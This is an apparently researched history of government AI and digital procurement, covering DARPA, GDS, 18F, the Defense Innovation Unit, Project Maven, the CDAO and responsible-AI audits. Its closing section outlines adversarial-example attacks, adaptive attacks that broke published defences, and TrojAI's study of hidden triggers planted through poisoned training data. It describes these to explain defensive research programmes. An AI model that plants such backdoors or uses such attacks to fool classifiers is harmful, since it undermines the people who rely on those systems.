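The contests helped the car industry more than the Army, which fell far short of the 2015 goal. Google hired several leading competitors and started its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009. Some of the competitors' knowledge came from Strategic Computing. William "Red" Whittaker, whose laboratory had converted the Navlab van in the 1980s, led Carnegie Mellon's teams in all three races. DARPA has held other contests since, including the AI Cyber Challenge.

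### CALO and Siri

During the period of the vehicle races, DARPA also funded a software office assistant by contract. It was called CALO, short for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes", and SRI, the institute that had built Shakey, led the project from 2003 to 2008. Hundreds of researchers at more than 20 institutions worked on software to sort email, prepare for meetings, keep track of tasks and learn its user's habits. To test whether the learning helped, they compared a version that had been used for some time with one that had not.

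SRI set up a company called Siri at the end of 2007 to make a consumer assistant. One of its founders, Adam Cheyer, had been a leading engineer on CALO. US rules generally let a contractor keep the rights to what it invents with federal money, so SRI could commercialise the work. Siri released an iPhone app in February 2010, Apple bought the company two months later, and the assistant became part of the iPhone in 2011.

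Siri was only partly a product of DARPA funding. Public money reached it by at least two routes, the CALO project and decades of speech research, but private investors paid for the final stage of development. In that stage, the founders concentrated on something CALO had not been built for, getting a phone to book a table or find a taxi through other companies' websites. For speech recognition, Apple relied on Nuance, which had its own roots in DARPA's speech work. Nuance had begun as an SRI spin-off and by then also owned Dragon's dictation software.

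### The programme manager and the selected sample

The officials who ran these programmes had unusual freedom. A DARPA programme manager typically joins from a university, a company or the armed forces and stays for three to five years. The manager proposes a programme, chooses the teams, visits them and can stop funding those that disappoint. Most grant agencies have panels of outside scientists rank the proposals, and officials largely follow the ranking.

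Stephen Squires used this freedom when he ran the computer architecture work in Strategic Computing. He gave small sums to many new designs and larger sums to those that worked when their builders added more processors. Roland and Shiman credit him with helping to prove that machines with thousands of processors were practical. But he steered money and purchases towards two suppliers, Intel and Thinking Machines. He lost his post after a critical GAO report in 1993, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the following year.

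In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) try to say when the "ARPA model" is worth copying. They say its essential features are a flexible organisation and programme managers with the authority to design programmes and to select and manage projects. They think it suits research with a practical mission, on an early-stage technology whose progress could soon speed up, in a field where existing funders and companies are leaving good ideas unexplored. Speech recognition in the mid-1980s fits that description fairly well, but buying a mature product does not. Other governments have adopted versions of the model, including Britain, with its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

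Much of the enthusiasm for copying DARPA rests on a list of its successes, which is a selected sample. DARPA's directors tell Congress about the successes but never mention Strategic Computing, according to Roland and Shiman, who suggest that perhaps 85% of the agency's attempts fail. That rate might be acceptable, since one success on the scale of the internet would outweigh many failures. But the successes alone don't show whether DARPA chose better than another funder would have with the same money, or how much would have happened anyway. IBM, after all, had laid the foundations of modern speech recognition in the 1970s.

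The better evidence comes from ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, because researchers have been able to study applicants it rejected. Azoulay's collaborators Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that its managers often backed proposals on which reviewers disagreed, and that these projects did no worse in the short term. Goldstein and other colleagues later followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. The start-ups patented more than both rejected applicants and similar clean-energy firms. They also did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than the similar firms.

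ARPA-E funds energy technology and has no military customer, so the findings may not apply to AI. A comparable study of DARPA would need its files on failed and rejected projects. When DARPA moved offices in the early 1990s, its computing staff ignored repeated reminders to pack their records, and most of a roomful of records was abandoned or thrown away.

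## 2010 to 2018: governments build digital service agencies

DARPA could judge its contractors partly because it hired specialists to choose and visit them. Few civilian departments had such specialists in 2010. Over the next six years, Britain, the United States and Singapore set up digital service agencies to provide them. None of these agencies worked mainly on AI at first, but the British and Singaporean ones later built AI tools with much the same methods.

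### Failed projects in Britain and the United States

Britain's largest failure was the National Programme for IT, a health service programme that began in 2002 with a budget of about £6 billion. One supplier, CSC, agreed to install its patient record system in 166 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. By 2011 only 10 had it, according to ITPro's *Defunct NHS IT project still costing UK taxpayers billions, MPs claim*. Ministers dismantled the programme that year, but existing contracts kept costing money. MPs later put the likely total cost above £9.8 billion and the benefits at £3.7 billion, according to Silicon UK's *Taxpayer To Continue Bankrolling “Dismantled” NHS IT Project*.

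In July 2011 a committee of MPs called the government's reliance on large contractors, combined with its lack of in-house skills, a "recipe for rip-offs". Departments had outsourced whole IT services, and the staff who understood the systems had moved to the suppliers. Some sources told the committee that government paid seven to ten times the commercial rate. UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on Government and IT* (2011) reports that nobody could check this because the government did not collect the information needed. Silicon UK reported that Intellect, the suppliers' trade body, disputed the claim that small firms were at a disadvantage.

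HealthCare.gov, the US federal website for buying health insurance, suffered outages and malfunctions as soon as it opened on 1 October 2013. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, had awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies rather than giving the whole job to one giant supplier, according to an audit summary that beSpacific reposted.

The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the US health department's watchdog, interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors and concluded that the most serious problem was a lack of clear leadership. Officials kept changing the requirements, which left less time to build the site. Managers resisted bad news and never seriously considered a delay. Boyd (2015) reported in Federal Times that the watchdog also advised the agency to consider a lead systems integrator for complex projects. An integrator is responsible for making the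 pieces work together, and small contracts are of little use if nobody does that job.

Officials, contractors and outside experts had the site working for large numbers of users within two months. They worked as one team regardless of employer, measured the site's performance and focused on the most important functions. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

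### Four agencies with different powers

The British agency came first. The minister Francis Maude asked Martha Lane Fox, an internet entrepreneur, to review Directgov, the government's public website. In *Directgov 2010 and beyond*, Lane Fox (2010) called for "revolution not evolution", with a single website for all departments and one team to run it in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. According to the Cabinet Office's *Digital by default proposed for government services*, her review estimated that moving 30% of the public's dealings with government online could save more than £1.3 billion a year. Maude was "minded to accept" the proposals in full, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) opened in 2011.

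The American teams were only partly a response to HealthCare.gov. Officials at the White House and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US agencies can use, began planning a team in January 2013, nine months before the website opened. GSA launched the team in March 2014 as 18F, named after its address at 1800 F Street in Washington. The US Digital Service followed in August 2014, inside the White House budget office. Its first head, Mikey Dickerson, was a former Google engineer who had helped to repair HealthCare.gov.

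Singapore created its Government Technology Agency (GovTech) in October 2016 from part of a technology regulator. GovTech employs engineers directly and places IT staff in ministries. It inherited Singpass, a national login in use since 2003, so it did not have to persuade ministries to adopt a new one.

| Agency | Control over other bodies' spending | Standards | Who pays for its work |
|---|---|---|---|
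| GDS | Can refuse digital and technology spending above set thresholds | Compulsory for large public services from 2014 | Mostly a central budget |
| 18F | None | Guides and training | Client agencies, by the hour |
| US Digital Service | None of its own, though its parent office reviews agency budgets | An advisory "playbook" | Mostly a central budget |
| GovTech | Runs bulk IT tenders for ministries | Government-wide IT rules | Central money and charges to ministries |

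GDS had the strongest formal powers of the three Western teams. Departments had to submit spending requests at key stages of a project, with lower thresholds for anything the public would use. According to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017), departments needed approval for digital spending above £100,000, other technology spending above £5 million, and any new public website or app, whatever it cost. Eight people at GDS handled about 500 requests a year. GDS also restricted technology contracts worth more than £100 million, because it thought long deals with large suppliers had shut out competitors and reduced departments' own skills.

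GDS's second power was to enforce the Digital Service Standard through inspection. From April 2014, its assessors examined any service with more than 100,000 transactions a year at three points during development before accepting it on GOV.UK as a live service. They had completed 283 assessments by the end of 2016, and departments passed 66% of them.

18F had to persuade other agencies to hire it, and they were free to ignore its advice. For fiscal 2016 it charged them between $146 and $205 an hour, depending on the employee's seniority. At first it mostly built websites and software, but it increasingly taught agencies how to buy them well. For example, it drafted a tender for a child welfare data system on behalf of the health department.

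### How their method changes a purchase

Under the older approach, a department that wanted a new licensing service would write down everything the software had to do, choose one bidder and wait, often for years. If the requirements were wrong, the department would find out late and pay the supplier for changes.

The digital teams start with research, in a stage GDS calls discovery. Staff watch people apply for licences, find out where they get stuck, and look at the old systems that hold the records. In the alpha stage, a small team tries out several prototypes, including some it expects to throw away. In the beta stage, the team builds working software for a limited number of real users, and the service goes live when it is good enough for everyone. The department decides after each stage whether to continue.

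Contracts also have to change. Under modular contracting, the department buys one usable part of the system, or a few months of a team's time, and signs the next contract once it has seen the result. US law had encouraged this since 1996, with a target of delivering each increment within 18 months of the tender, so a lack of skills held agencies back more than a lack of permission. Each part needs a documented connection to the rest, and the department's own engineers have to test whether the parts work together. Open code, which anyone may read and reuse, makes it easier for a second supplier to take over.

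Consider an illustrative choice between two ways of buying the same system:

| | One contract | Staged contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Users first try working software | After three years | After one year |
| Spent by then | £30 million | £10 million, including £2 million on research and prototypes |
| Total cost if the department stops there | £35 million, including a £5 million exit fee | £10 million |
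| Total cost if the system succeeds | £50 million | £55 million |

The staged route costs £5 million more when all goes well, because the department pays for extra tenders and its own engineers, but it saves £25 million when the project fails. If *p* is the chance of failure, the expected cost in £ million is 35*p* + 50(1 − *p*) for the single contract and 10*p* + 55(1 − *p*) for the staged one. Staging is cheaper on average when *p* is above one in six. This calculation assumes that the first part reveals the fault and that somebody is then willing to stop the project. Some faults appear only when all the parts run together under heavy use, so an early trial will miss them.

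### What the auditors found

GDS reported that its spending controls saved £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016, but the figure is uncertain. Government internal auditors gave only "moderate assurance" to the claims for 2015–16, because the calculations compared projected costs before the projects had finished. In 2013, the National Audit Office judged that only 41% of the savings from spending controls were likely to last. Reviewers also spent 47% of their time on requests for less than £1 million, which yielded only 1% of the savings.

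The contract reforms had a modest effect on which companies received government money. Small and medium-sized firms made 64% of the sales on G-Cloud, an online catalogue of cloud services that GDS had introduced. But large companies still received 94% of government spending with digital and technology suppliers in 2015–16, down less than one percentage point from three years earlier.

GDS also chose 25 busy public services to redesign as examples for the rest of government. By March 2015, 15 were live and five were in public trials. GDS assessed the 22 with enough data and found that the expected benefits over ten years exceeded the costs in 12 cases and fell short in ten.

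The worst result of the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) was GOV.UK Verify, a shared system that let people prove their identity online. To avoid creating one central database of citizens, GDS paid companies such as Experian and the Post Office to check each person's identity. The companies could consult credit histories, passports and driving licences, but not tax or benefit records, so they could have difficulty verifying people with little credit history or no passport.

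The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) compared the results with GDS's plans:

| Measure | Plan | Result by February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 19 |
| Success rate for sign-ups | 90% | 48% |
| Benefits, 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £873 million | £217 million, on GDS's revised estimate |

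The auditors could not reproduce even the lower estimate of benefits. Verify and its predecessor had cost at least £154 million by September 2018. GDS had expected the companies' prices to fall as more people joined, but it still paid about £22 for each new identity check at the usual level of security. It planned to charge departments £1.20 a year per user, so a person who used one service would have had to keep using it for 18 years before the charges covered the cost of the check. Six departments and agencies paid none of their invoices, and GDS's parent department had sent one agency's invoices to the wrong address.

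GDS neglected its own method with Verify. It never fully analysed how existing services identified their customers or stored their data, which is the purpose of discovery. It also made poor use of the right to stop a project. Verify went through five business cases and more than 20 reviews, and in 2016 sign-ups were already less than half the forecast, but the government did not announce an end to funding until October 2018. In reply to the auditors, the government said such challenges were to be expected "at the forefront of new technology", according to BBC News' *Verify*. That is a better justification for a failed trial than for the later business cases.

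18F's agreement with GSA required it to recover its costs from clients, but it lost $31.66 million between its launch and June 2016, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016). Managers forecast revenue of $84 million for fiscal 2016, and they kept hiring even though 18F had earned only $28 million after three quarters. One director wrote that some colleagues "don't give rip about the losses". In half of the 202 agreements the inspectors checked, the period of work began before both sides had signed.

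Staff spent 52% of their time on work that 18F could not bill, including a new logo and a chat program that discouraged the word "guys". This unbillable time explains little of the loss. 18F's financial model needed staff to bill only 50% to 53% of their time, and they billed 48%. Billing 53% would have raised revenue by about 10%, but 18F needed almost 50% more revenue to cover its costs in fiscal 2016.

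Leaders of the General Services Administration (GSA) replied that new programmes often lose money at first and that they expected to recover the losses. A later GSA inquiry found that the funding source was lawful but that the leaders of 18F's parent service had committed "gross mismanagement". The inspectors had examined 18F's accounts and contracts but did not assess the quality of its software. GSA closed 18F in 2025.

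### Did the central teams have enough authority?

Critics of the British model argue that GDS could improve web pages but could not make departments change the systems behind them. In nearly two-thirds of its example services, the online improvements did not lead departments to reconfigure their older systems or run them more efficiently. GDS offered little guidance on replacing those systems, and had only one person to advise every department on the security of digital services. Its spending veto also often came too late. In 2016–17, GDS first saw 40% of the projects when they reached the full business case.

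Verify had the same problem as many DARPA prototypes: the organisation that built it did not control its intended users' budgets. GDS did not make it compulsory early on, and the tax authority, HMRC, offered it alongside its own login. Farmers found Verify so difficult that the Rural Payments Agency went back to its previous registration process, with drop-in centres and a telephone helpline.

Defenders can point to GOV.UK, which GDS launched in October 2012. GDS had moved all departments' websites there by December 2014, and several departments told the auditors that GDS's disruptive early role had helped. On this view, the problem is that senior officials do not listen to their specialists. Auditors who reviewed 25 years of digital programmes found that digital leaders understood the issues but struggled to get decision-makers' attention, according to Civil Service World's *NAO report finds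 ‘consistent underperformance’ of government digital programmes over 25 years*.

More authority for the central team would have helped with the old systems, but it could have made Verify worse. HMRC had a good reason not to adopt Verify for every service, since it could not handle businesses or accountants acting for clients. A central team can safely impose a common product when departments' needs are nearly the same, as with publishing web pages, but otherwise it first has to learn how their needs differ.

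Staffing limits how much any team can learn. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) found that digital specialists made up 4% of British civil servants, compared with an industry average of 8% to 12%, and that 37% of the government's campaigns to recruit them failed. Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address long-standing digital procurement issues* reports that a new centre of expertise in digital buying was due to have 24 experts, alongside about 6,000 commercial staff across government, most of them generalists.

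### Judging a supplier's claims

An in-house team needs to know which cases a supplier's success rate excludes. In January 2017, the companies checking identities for Verify confirmed the identity of 71% of people who completed an application. That rate excluded everyone who gave up before completing one. Only 44% of visits in which someone started the process ended with a verified identity.

Even the second figure did not measure how many people reached the service they wanted. At the driver licensing agency in 2018, 38 of every 100 people who tried to use Verify created an account. About three of those 38 then gave details that did not match the agency's records, so roughly 35 reached the service. To count these people, the team needs access to the department's data and enough knowledge of the old systems to see where a match could fail.

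The team also needs to know how the price changes if fewer people use the product than the supplier predicts, and what it would cost to stop using it. It should ask what the department would have spent without the product, since most of Verify's claimed benefits were money that departments had supposedly saved by not building alternative systems. GDS based its estimates of these savings partly on spending requests it had rejected, and the auditors pointed out that such requests were likely to be unusually expensive.

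## 2017 to 2024: defence ministries set up offices to buy commercial AI

For decades DARPA could steer AI research because it paid for so much of it. By the mid-2010s, companies such as Google were doing the leading work with money from advertising and other consumer businesses, and they could turn the Pentagon down. Defence officials now had to buy the technology from companies, and the Pentagon opened the Defense Innovation Unit in 2015 to bring in commercial products. The unit has classed 11 of the department's 14 critical technology priorities as commercial.

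Someone who buys a finished product usually sees it late and may never see the data behind it, whereas a research manager can visit a team for years and stop the work early. The supplier also has other customers to please and investors who want steady sales. The unit warned that investors judge how serious the Pentagon is by its production contracts, because a start-up can't grow on one-off awards.

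### The Defense Innovation Unit

The unit's first office was in Mountain View, California, close to the companies it hoped to attract. At first it mostly made introductions. In 2016 it began to buy prototypes through a process called a commercial solutions opening, which GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) sets out stage by stage:

1. A military partner, such as an Air Force command, brings a problem. The unit's staff check that companies already sell something relevant and write a problem statement in place of a requirements document. It usually runs to about half a page, according to MeriTalk.
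2. Companies answer within about ten days, typically in no more than five pages or 15 slides.
3. The most promising companies pitch their products, then submit full proposals and negotiate. This should take 60 to 90 days.
4. The winners build and test prototypes for 12 to 24 months under other transaction agreements.
5. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon may sign a production contract with the company.

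The unit could not make anyone take the fifth step. Its military partners supplied more than 90% of the money for prototypes and decided whether to buy the result. The unit's main contribution was knowledge of the market. In one project, the Air Force and other agencies wanted to use commercial data to detect interference with satellite navigation. The military partner told GAO that it would have struggled to choose a supplier without the unit's help because the industry was changing so quickly.

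The unit made 450 prototype awards in fiscal years 2016 to 2023, and 85% of them missed the 90-day goal. The average time was about 172 days. Officials kept the target and described it as an ideal.

By the end of that period, 62 of the 450 agreements, or 14%, had led to production. The unit reports a success rate of 51% because it counts only projects with at least one completed prototype. This measure is fairer to work still in progress, but a production contract can be small or late. The Navy's underwater drone prototype was finished in 2019, but the Navy didn't buy the drone until 2023. The unit's own leaders concluded in 2023 that its work had had a limited effect, partly because they were poorly placed to solve the Pentagon's problems with buying in quantity.

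Congress then raised the unit's funding from $185 million in fiscal 2023 to $983 million in fiscal 2024, including $589 million to help put products into service. Its director, Doug Beck, told the House Armed Services Committee that it awarded 81 prototype contracts that year from 2,436 proposals and moved 13 products into production. But in September 2024 the unit still had no measurable goals for its new strategy, so GAO could not tell whether the extra money was solving the military's most important problems.

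### One purchase: predicting aircraft faults

The process worked fairly well when the unit bought maintenance software from C3.ai. Aircraft parts were failing without warning, which grounded aircraft and left mechanics waiting for spares. The software looks for patterns in maintenance and logistics data that tend to come before a fault, and alerts staff to replace the part early.

C3.ai first tried its predictive maintenance software on several Air Force aircraft, including the E-3 Sentry radar plane and the C-5 Galaxy transport. In 2019 the unit passed the software to Air Force and Army customers. A further agreement, worth up to $95 million, let all the services and other federal agencies use it, according to ASDNews' *US Defense Department Awards C3.ai $95M Contract Vehicle* (2020). The Air Force later made its version, PANDA, the official system for predictive maintenance, according to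 Hardin's *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*. C3 AI reports that the Air Force used up its initial $100 million contract ceiling and raised it to $450 million, through October 2029.

The Defense Innovation Unit credits the software with a 40% cut in unscheduled maintenance on high-priority parts of Air Force aircraft and a 24% cut in severe in-flight malfunctions in the Army. To measure the software's effect, the services would need to compare these aircraft with similar ones maintained in the usual way. The purchase had an advantage over many AI projects because the Air Force already had a maintenance budget and an office responsible for spending it well, and mechanics could check a prediction by inspecting the part.

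### Project Maven

Drones were recording far more video than military analysts could watch. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, issued a memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (Department of Defense, 2017), that set up a team to automate part of the analysts' work. The team became known as Project Maven, and its first task was to help analysts process drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State.

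Work told the team to organise the labelling of data and to develop, buy or adapt algorithms. To label the data, people went through video frames, marked each object of interest and recorded what it was. A computer vision program learned from these examples to find similar objects in new footage and alert an analyst. Colonel Drew Cukor told the Department of Defense's news service that the team started with 38 classes of object. He said an algorithm was about 75 lines of code inside a much larger package of software and hardware, so getting the package to run on military systems was a large part of the job.

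Work also told the team to find the computing power it needed and to add its software to existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. This probably helped Maven avoid the "valley of death", because those programmes already had budgets and users. The team reported directly to Work every month, which gave it a senior ally if another office was slow to cooperate. It began with six members, and within months analysts were using its software against the Islamic State, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The magazine reported strong praise from these users, but their praise does not show how many objects the software missed.

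### The Google protest and who took over

Google joined Maven in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. Its executives described the deal as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow far larger, The Intercept (2018) reported. Many employees learned about the contract in February 2018. More than 3,100 soon signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They feared that the software could improve the targeting of drone strikes, Shane and Wakabayashi reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*.

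By mid-May the letter had close to 4,000 signatures, some employees had resigned, and more than 90 academics had written in support. According to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*, Google replied that it was providing only open-source software, which the military could use without its help. This defence was weaker than it sounded, since the Pentagon presumably signed the contract to get engineers who could adapt the software. But it also meant that the Pentagon could keep using the software if Google withdrew. In June 2018 Google announced it would not renew the contract.

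CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Palantir, a data analysis company, joined Maven shortly after Google left and has been its main industry partner since. Contract records suggest that Microsoft and Amazon may also have worked on the project. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft began work worth $30 million in 2019 and Amazon began work worth $20 million in 2020, both as subcontractors to ECS. Their subcontracts do not mention Maven by name, but ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit* notes that others under the same ECS deals do.

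In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Jack Poulson questions whether Palantir replaced Google. Poulson, who found the Microsoft and Amazon subcontracts, notes that Maven also covered satellite images and social media, and that public records do not show what Microsoft and Amazon did afterwards.

The Pentagon lost one supplier to the protest, but ECS, the contractor that hired the suppliers, stayed and found others. ECS had been the main support contractor since September 2017 and had won more than $364 million in Maven contracts by the time the Pentagon prepared to move the project out of headquarters, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. Google later changed its position, and by May 2026 it was telling staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military, Fortune (2026) reported.

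### From the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to the CDAO

In June 2018, the month of Google's announcement, the Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to do for the whole department what Maven was doing for intelligence. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had overseen Maven. One of the centre's early projects was predictive maintenance for H-60 helicopters, which C3.ai's software also came to cover, so two central offices were working on much the same problem.

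In December 2021 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered the creation of the CDAO. It opened in 2022 and absorbed the centre, the Defense Digital Service (a team of software engineers much like the civilian digital agencies) and parts of the chief data officer's organisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

The merger was incomplete from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* explains that the chief data officer was to work with the CDAO but, by statute, still report through the chief information officer.

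| Body | What it could buy | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit (2015) | Prototypes of commercial products, mostly with partners' money | Nothing; the services chose whether to buy |
| Project Maven (2017) | Labelled data, algorithms and computing power for intelligence work | The merger of similar AI projects within defence intelligence |
| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (2018) | AI tools for shared use; from 2021, up to $75 million a year in new contracts under its own authority | Little; the services had to coordinate AI projects above $15 million a year with it |
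| CDAO (2022) | Data and AI tools for the whole department | Policy and guidance, which the services carried out with their own staff and money |

Neither central office had much control over how the services spent their AI budgets. In June 2023 GAO found that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and warned that its "fragmented approach" risked waste, Inside Defense reported. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the CDAO was late with its AI policy and with a plan to carry out its strategy (*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* work on AI governance, 2024).

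In August 2025, the Pentagon placed the CDAO under the research and engineering chief, so it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts feared that this would reduce its influence. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) quotes Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting deputy head, as saying that the move had let staff "move much more quickly". The office could have delivered tools faster and still lost influence over policy.

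### The ethical principles and the plan to apply them

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. An advisory board whose chairman, Eric Schmidt, had previously run Google drafted them. In outline, they require AI to be:

- responsible: staff use appropriate judgement and remain accountable for the system
- equitable: staff take deliberate steps to limit unintended bias
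- traceable: staff understand how the system was developed and can audit its data and methods
- reliable: the system has well-defined uses, and staff test it for those uses throughout its life
- governable: staff can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off

These are too general to put straight into a contract. To make "reliable" specific for software that finds vehicles in drone video, for example, a buyer might specify daylight desert footage, set a maximum share of vehicles the software may miss, and test it on video the supplier has never seen. Someone then has to prevent its use at night until it passes another test.

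In May 2021 the deputy secretary set out six "tenets" for this work, on subjects such as governance, testing and staff training. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in 2022. It divided the work into 64 "lines of effort", each assigned to specific offices, which were meant to produce the tools, procedures and staff needed to apply the principles from design to daily use. The CDAO was to provide central guidance, while the services and defence agencies did most of the work. The plan also presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that commanders would use systems they trusted.

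### What the auditors found in 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of the plan published in October 2026, reported that 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete in April that year, nearly four years after the plan appeared. This count is only a rough measure of progress because it gives a major testing tool the same weight as a minor administrative task. The Pentagon had also authorised ten responsible AI posts at the CDAO in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026.

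The council that was meant to bring the services together to solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that they had faced difficulties during that time which talking with others could have eased. The council still had no charter setting out responsibilities or how often it should meet.

In the summer of 2025, GAO also surveyed ten military services, commands and agencies about one AI project each. Nine had at least begun to set up oversight bodies. But four said none of their project's requirements matched the responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten cases cannot represent the 378 the Pentagon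 had counted by February 2026.

Some of the gaps came from buying commercial products. In Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force respondent complained about the lack of transparency in the data and algorithms of suppliers' proprietary models, and a Marine Corps respondent said the responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force complaint shows how hard it is to apply the "traceable" principle to a product the Pentagon did not build. Officials need to negotiate access to information about the data and algorithms before they sign a contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

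Pentagon officials told GAO that the CDAO was unlikely to fill vacancies or add staff while it restructured after its move under the research chief. They said the council had stopped meeting because its organisers were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

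The reorganisation can explain why hiring stopped after August 2025, but not any vacancies in the two years before. The explanation for the council is more convincing, because a small team would have had to choose between organising meetings and writing guidance. It also suggests that the staff shortage was part of the cause.

The tenets' weak legal status probably mattered too. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that they came in a memo, not a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). A programme manager with a deadline could therefore put them off with little consequence. The Pentagon's leaders also had other priorities by January 2026, when Hegseth said that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging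 Technology disagrees, arguing that responsible AI is the same thing as AI that works in operations. Daniels has a good case on testing, because soldiers need to know when a system will fail, but some reviews take time that a commander may not have.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October 2026.

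### Britain, France and China

Britain divides the work among several bodies. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research agency, runs AI research and advises on what to buy. The Defence AI Centre, which dates from 2022, helps the armed forces adopt AI and share tools. In July 2025 the ministry added UK Defence Innovation, with a protected budget of £400 million a year, to buy new technology quickly. The ministry's rules on responsible AI have more force than the American tenets. A November 2024 directive applies across the ministry and requires each defence organisation to name a senior officer responsible for AI ethics and safety.

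France has put more of its effort into one agency. The defence ministry created AMIAD, its AI agency, in 2024 with a budget of around €300 million a year. AMIAD employs its own engineers and runs a supercomputer for classified work, so it can build sensitive systems itself and is better able to check what suppliers offer. It also works with private companies. In January 2026 the ministry announced an agreement to use models from the French AI company Mistral under AMIAD's supervision.

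China's military has also come to depend for AI on companies outside its old defence industry. Cole McFaul and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 of the military's published AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were among the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were newer or less traditional suppliers with no declared state ownership. The notices leave out secret purchases and do not show whether a product worked or whether any unit used it.

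## 2016 to 2026: research agencies fund work on making AI reliable

By 2016 the armed forces were about to start buying AI models built by companies, and they needed ways to find out when a model would fail. Research managers therefore looked for problems that would affect soldiers and intelligence analysts sooner than advertising businesses. They wanted to know whether a model could explain its answers, whether an enemy could fool it, and whether someone had tampered with it before delivery.

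In September 2018 DARPA promised more than $2 billion over several years for its AI Next campaign, which covered much of this work. The agency's current AI spending is hard to separate from its other spending. Its total budget was about $4.1 billion in fiscal 2024, and an official said that year that some 70% of its programmes used AI in some form. DARPA has six technical offices, for biology, defence sciences, information processing, microsystems, strategic technology and tactical technology. The information office has the broadest AI remit. In May 2026 DARPA restored that office's old name, the Information Processing Techniques Office, which it had when Licklider first ran it (DARPA, 2026).

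### Explanations, altered inputs and hidden triggers

DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in 2016 and funded it until 2021. The agency wanted to find out whether machine-learning systems could explain their decisions well enough for users to know when to rely on them. About a dozen teams built such systems and ran experiments in which some people saw explanations and others saw only the system's answers. For an image classifier, the explanation was often a heat map marking the parts of a picture that most affected the answer.

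David Gunning, who had managed the programme, and his colleagues reported in a 2021 retrospective that people liked having explanations, but that explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of reading an explanation could also make people do worse. An explanation can also misrepresent the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's learned settings with random numbers and found that some popular explanation methods still produced nearly the same heat maps. Those maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture, so they revealed little about what the model had learned.

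DARPA's next programme dealt with deliberate attempts to deceive AI models. A few altered pixels, or a printed sticker in view of a camera, can make a classifier mistake one object for another. If *x* is the image, *y* its correct label and *L* the model's error, the attacker looks for a change *δ* that makes *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) as large as possible while keeping *δ* too small for people to notice or confining it to one patch. In the best-known defence, adversarial training, developers create such images and train the model to label them correctly. This helps most against the kinds of attack the developers anticipated.

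DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to find defences that would hold against many kinds of attack. Its teams worked on theory, new defences and a public test platform, Armory, where researchers could run the same attacks against competing defences. GARD did not produce a general defence. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one instead of reusing standard attacks, which showed how much the field needed better testing. GARD's most useful products were probably its test tools, which DARPA was passing to the CDAO by 2024.

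The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to address tampering with AI models. Someone who can alter a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger, or trojan. For example, a model that reads road signs might work perfectly until it sees a stop sign with a yellow square on it, and then report a speed limit. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, because the tester would have to include the yellow square by chance.

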